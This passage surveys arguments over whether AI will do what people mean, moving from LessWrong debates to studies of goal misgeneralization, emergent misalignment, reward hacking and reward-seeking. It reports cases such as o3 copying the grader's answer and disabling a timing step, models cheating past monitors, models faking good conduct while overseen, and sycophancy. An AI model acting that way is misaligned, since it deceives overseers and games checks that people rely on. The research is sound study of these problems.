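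The experiments are less damaging to the rest of the argument. No CoinRun agent knew what its makers wanted and disregarded it, so the results don't count against step 9. Shah and colleagues point out that they built many of their examples to display the effect, so these can't show how common it is, although the agent that followed the bad bot already existed. The remedy can also be simple. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *CoinRun* (2023) reports a different training method whose agent went for the coin in the new levels without any further information about rewards. Engineers can break a coincidence they know about, but for a system that works in the whole world, they would have to guess which of the things that stayed constant in training will change later.

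*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues gave several large language models extra training on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational framing. The result with the educational framing suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the effect, which depended on the impression that someone was slipping the code to an unsuspecting user.

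This again counts against step 2, because random breakage would not look like a broad shift in conduct. It also gives Loosemore some support. He expected a machine with a fault in one area to misbehave in others, where people would notice, and here a narrow fault did spread visibly. However, it changed how the models treated people, while his argument depends on the fault reducing their competence.

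### Loosemore's "Maverick Nanny"

Loosemore argued his side in a conference paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), and LessWrong users debated a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, in May 2015. He traces the doomsday stories to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In these stories, the AI reaches a conclusion, its programmers protest that it is plainly a mistake, and the AI carries on as if its reasoning could not have gone wrong.

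Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts have fuzzy boundaries, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. If it still had to act as if it were infallible, the contradiction would either cripple it before it became dangerous or lead it to redesign itself to take more context into account. Loosemore recommends building that kind of machine from the start, using large numbers of simple elements that together settle on whatever best satisfies many weak constraints. He thinks human brains work this way, so about seven billion examples already existed, while there were no examples of the logic-based kind.

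He was right that general AI would look more like a network of simple elements than a logic engine. But the CoinRun agent was also a neural network, with no written goal to take literally, and it still ran past the coin.

The main objection came from a commenter on the longer version. Suppose the programmers write a rule called B001 that is meant to capture benevolence but doesn't. The AI uses all its intelligence to maximize B001. It may realize that humans meant something else by benevolence, but nothing in its program makes that matter, so it has no reason to switch to the rule they should have written. Loosemore answered that his paper had already refuted this standard argument, and that by "benevolence" he meant the ordinary human kind.

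That doesn't answer the objection. An AI aware of its own fallibility has good reason to double-check whether the dopamine drip maximizes B001. The programmers' protest is evidence about what they wanted, and the AI can believe it completely. The AI has made a mistake only if its goal refers to what they wanted, and in the example the goal doesn't.

Loosemore's stronger answer is to make the goal refer to the programmers' intentions, through what he calls checking code, which compares each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why the AI hadn't checked with them before the rewiring. A check required before every action would cover that one too, and the AI would skip it only if someone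 had ranked efficiency above the check. He has a point, and it fits what both sides accepted in the 2011 thread about limits, that a limit has to be part of the goal. But the programmers then have to get the check right the first time, including whom the AI must ask, how much of the plan it must disclose, and what counts as persuading them unfairly.

Kaj Sotala, who had argued MIRI's side in earlier papers, partly agreed with Loosemore in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). He accepted that an AI able to stack blocks on request, turn off the lights and discuss a line of its own sonnet must already use a great deal of context about what people intend. If it ignored all that context when told to "make humans happy", it would have failed much simpler tests first, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block. Sotala gave up the claim that safe AI is so hard that humanity's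 best minds would probably fail at it, but still held that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts. One of his reasons is that many people may behave well largely because others can punish them, and an AI could likewise learn good conduct only as a way to get by while its testers are in charge. Such an AI would follow simple requests and give the right answer about dopamine drips for as long as the testers could switch it off.

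## The argument that software keeps getting better at doing what people mean

Kruel's third argument starts from the record of ordinary software. He put it in the 2013 thread as a challenge of five lines, which run roughly like this:

1. Today's software understands and does what people mean better than earlier software did.
2. The next generation will be better at both than today's.
3. The one after that will be better still.
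4. And so on.
5. Software becomes superhuman at understanding what people mean, and catastrophically worse than every earlier generation at doing it.

Kruel asked what happens between the third line and the fifth, and how his opponents justify it. His examples of progress were IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Both cope with loosely worded requests, while a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, needs that code to be exact. Kruel's challenge is compatible with Bensinger's distinction between understanding what people mean and caring about it. He was asking why future software would understand what people mean without doing it, if the two abilities have improved together so far.

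### The comparison with narrow AI

Kruel also compared narrow AI, built for one kind of task, with the general AI that his opponents feared.

| | Narrow AI | General AI, as Kruel thought his opponents saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Can it in principle do what people intend? | Yes | Yes |
| When does it fail to? | When it is broken, for example when it mismanages memory | Whenever nobody has proved that it protects a perfect encoding of human values, or has a safe way to get one |
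| What happens then? | It crashes, freezes or halts | It works superbly, except that it defeats its purpose and destroys everything people value |
| What if its makers limit its time or resources? | It stays within the limits | It removes or bypasses them |

He meant the right-hand column to look absurd. One commenter replied that a general AI is a program too and always does what its makers programmed, which is a problem if that differs from what they intended.

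The left-hand column is wrong about a good deal of existing software. Another commenter gave the example of a spreadsheet with slightly wrong arithmetic, which keeps running but produces wrong answers. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published three years later, gives a better example. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This very narrow AI failed only in that it didn't do what it was meant to do, and it did no harm because it controlled only a boat in a video game.

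Kruel also argued that before people can build a machine that prevents errors better than they do, they must become much better at preventing errors themselves, and that people that careful would not create a threat to humanity by mistake. The reply was that "error" covers too many things here. Better tools can catch typing mistakes and faulty deductions, but even an automatic proof checker can only confirm what someone asked it to prove, which may not be what they needed to know.

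### Was there a trend?

Some of Kruel's opponents denied that software had made any relevant progress. One of them wrote that no program cares what its user wants, and that no realistic series of updates to Google Maps would produce a program that models its users accurately and has the goal of fulfilling their wishes. Kruel answered that if he wants a list of Fibonacci numbers and a short program prints one, the program has done what he wants, and he didn't see what "caring" would add. He is right about Fibonacci numbers because the request states everything the user wants, but a request to get someone out of a burning building leaves most of it unstated.

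The same opponent distrusted the method of defining a vague measure of "doing what you want", seeing it rise and extrapolating from that. Kruel said he meant the measure literally and asked, reasonably, what one should extrapolate from if not a trend. But his trend came from tasks where users could see the result. People notice when a map gives wrong directions or a phone gets their words wrong, and companies fix it. Such products are poor evidence about tasks whose results users can't judge.

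Another objection was that software's mistakes can become rarer while their consequences become catastrophically worse, because people give software more power. A commenter imagined a "Siri 2" that buys plane tickets on request. It would nearly always buy the right one, but it wouldn't account for its owner needing the money for groceries unless a programmer had thought of that. A program that misreads one request in a hundred while setting kitchen timers does less damage than one that misreads one in a million while running a power grid. Kruel wrote that AI would very likely lead to catastrophic events, and that he was rejecting only the dumb superintelligence scenario.

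One user predicted that the market would select agents that act as if they care. The other side agreed that buyers would select such software, but said that nearly all software that looks friendly falls short of Friendly AI. Someone then pointed out that successful products are at least friendly enough for people to want them. The other side replied that more powerful systems must meet a higher standard, since a can opener can be safe with almost no grasp of human values, a person needs much more, and a superintelligence would need more than a person has.

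Kruel guessed that his opponents' real answer was that the fourth line never happens, because a seed AI jumps very quickly from narrow ability to superhuman power. He granted that such a jump would make them right about the risk, but he did not expect one. His challenge is therefore a weaker argument against MIRI, which expected such a jump, but a good one against anyone who expects gradual progress. Progress has so far been gradual, so it is now possible to check whether understanding and doing have kept pace with each other.

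### Language models and Barnett's argument

Software has come to understand people better than Kruel's opponents expected. One of them wrote in 2013 that nobody could yet build software that understands humans at all, and that nobody knew how to make a program recognise that other agents have desires. Language models now do this in ordinary conversation.

Software also got better at doing what people mean once developers worked on it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This supports Kruel's expectation that developers would want software to do what people mean and would find ways to make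 it do so. But knowing more had not been enough to make the far larger model good at following instructions, so the improvement depended on what the developers chose to train.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) that MIRI had seen it as a central difficulty to produce a function that people could inspect and use to rate outcomes roughly as humans would. He thought GPT-4 could already do most of this, because when asked whether an action was acceptable, it gave about the answer a sensible person would. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He said explicitly that he was not accusing them of having predicted that AI would fail to understand human values.

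Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's picture of the world, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. He made the same distinction in his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

The record supports Yudkowsky's account of what MIRI predicted. The title of Bensinger's 2013 post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care," is enough to show this. But it doesn't refute Barnett's point, because Yudkowsky's essay is also about how hard it is to write a wish down. If the Outcome Pump's user could attach a language model and tell the device to favour futures that the model rates as acceptable, the model would reject both the exploding building and the fall from the window, even if nobody had anticipated the fall.

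The device would then search for the futures that the language model rates most highly. Some would be good rescues, but others would be scenes that the model overrates, and a more powerful search can find more of these. So Barnett's result helps only if a system optimised to score well with a judge ends up doing what the judge's ratings were supposed to represent. Developers now train AI in much this way, with an automated grader as the judge.

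### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the intended task. The CoastRunners boat did this without knowing what its makers wanted, but the interesting cases for the trend Kruel describes are models that reward hack even though they do know.

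METR, which independently tests AI models, published such cases in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, it searched the running program for the answer the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled a step the timer needed to measure properly. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of AI research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%) at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that the model could see the scoring code on the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether conduct like this matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

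That is a small-scale version of the split in Kruel's fifth line, and it happened without a seed AI. It is hardly a catastrophe, and it would be unfair to call these models "worse than all previous generations", since older models couldn't do most of these tasks at all. But the problem has not faded with newer models. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected the highest rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

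Developers do try to correct this, as Kruel expected. The obvious method is to have a monitor read each attempt and penalize cheating. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can backfire because a model can also escape the penalty by cheating in ways the monitor misses, which training then reinforces. The paper's alternative lets the model learn from the detected cheating but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. This can also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor never caught. The paper shows this only in small models with simple monitors.

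### Models that side with their grader

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on the conclusion. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) illustrates reward-seeking without reward hacking with a model that sees how to fake its way past some software tests but does the job properly because it works out that a grader would probably catch it.

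Such a model poses a difficulty for Kruel's argument because its users would see exactly the record he described, with each generation behaving better wherever people could check. Its behaviour would change only where it expected no grader, or one it could fool. One possible answer to his question about what happens between the third line and the fifth is that people start to give the software work they can't check, even if the software itself doesn't change.

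To find out whether real models are like this, researchers have to separate two motives that normally produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving models false beliefs. They took versions of o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained both further on invented documents such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Setting the grader against the leadership matters because a model told only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that everyone else favours it too.

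Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a version from early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents.

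The same drift appeared in harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences grew during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

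These numbers are evidence against the "doing" half of Kruel's first line. Over a single training run meant to make the model more capable, its behavior came to depend more on what it predicted would score well, even when that went against its developers' stated wishes. The numbers are weaker evidence about products, which Kruel had in mind, because companies give models safety training before release. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may only teach a reward-seeking model what its graders now reward, but their o3 results can't show whether it does.

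The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model.

### What training selects

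The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for how a behaviour spreads in reinforcement learning. In one batch of attempts, its weight changes by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. With the same advantage in score, a behaviour found in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one found in 1%. A behaviour that never occurs gains nothing. What the developers meant affects the result only through the scores.

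A behaviour can spread even when the grader doesn't score it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers constructed a trait that tended to accompany good actions but wasn't part of the reward function. Where the trait was already present, training on the actions changed how common it was, much as an equation from evolutionary biology predicted.

This way of thinking suggests why reward-seeking might grow as developers train models on more kinds of task. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all at one task, a trick that works only on that task gets 10,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick gets 100 chances, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still get all 10,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework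 for measuring such pressures. Researchers could use these measurements to compare and test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

The prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely comes from an earlier toy model on LessWrong, *Physics of RL*. It assumes that reward-seeking gives some advantage on average, and that skill at it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Under these assumptions, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. *Physics of RL* also assumes that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker, which its author calls probably pretty unrealistic. A commenter added that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though nobody would call it reward-seeking.

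Kruel could still be right despite the commenter's point. Trying to work out what the user means is also useful across tasks, so varied training should favour that habit too. If the grader always rewarded what people meant, this habit would score as well as following the grader, and training would not favour one over the other. Every grading mistake, however, favours models that follow the grader. Kruel's trend therefore depends on whether developers can improve their graders as fast as models get better at finding the faults.

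User satisfaction, which the market rewards most directly, is a measure of good behaviour with known faults. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies models trained to satisfy users who describe personal conflicts, some of whom are themselves to blame. After training, the models could still tell who was at fault, but they took the user's side more readily. Sceptics about the market had feared that conduct would get worse in this way even when understanding did not. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a more mixed theoretical result. In an isolated test environment, selection favours an agent that always does the task and considers nothing else, whatever goals its makers built in. That agent does very badly among people, so contact with users can correct some of what testing encourages.

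There is also direct evidence that developers can push models in the direction Kruel expected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that, across 318 training runs, changes to the reward function accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on several other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced this on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with 100 training steps of 512 attempts each. The model improved in areas they had not trained it on, and it behaved better when prompts pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.
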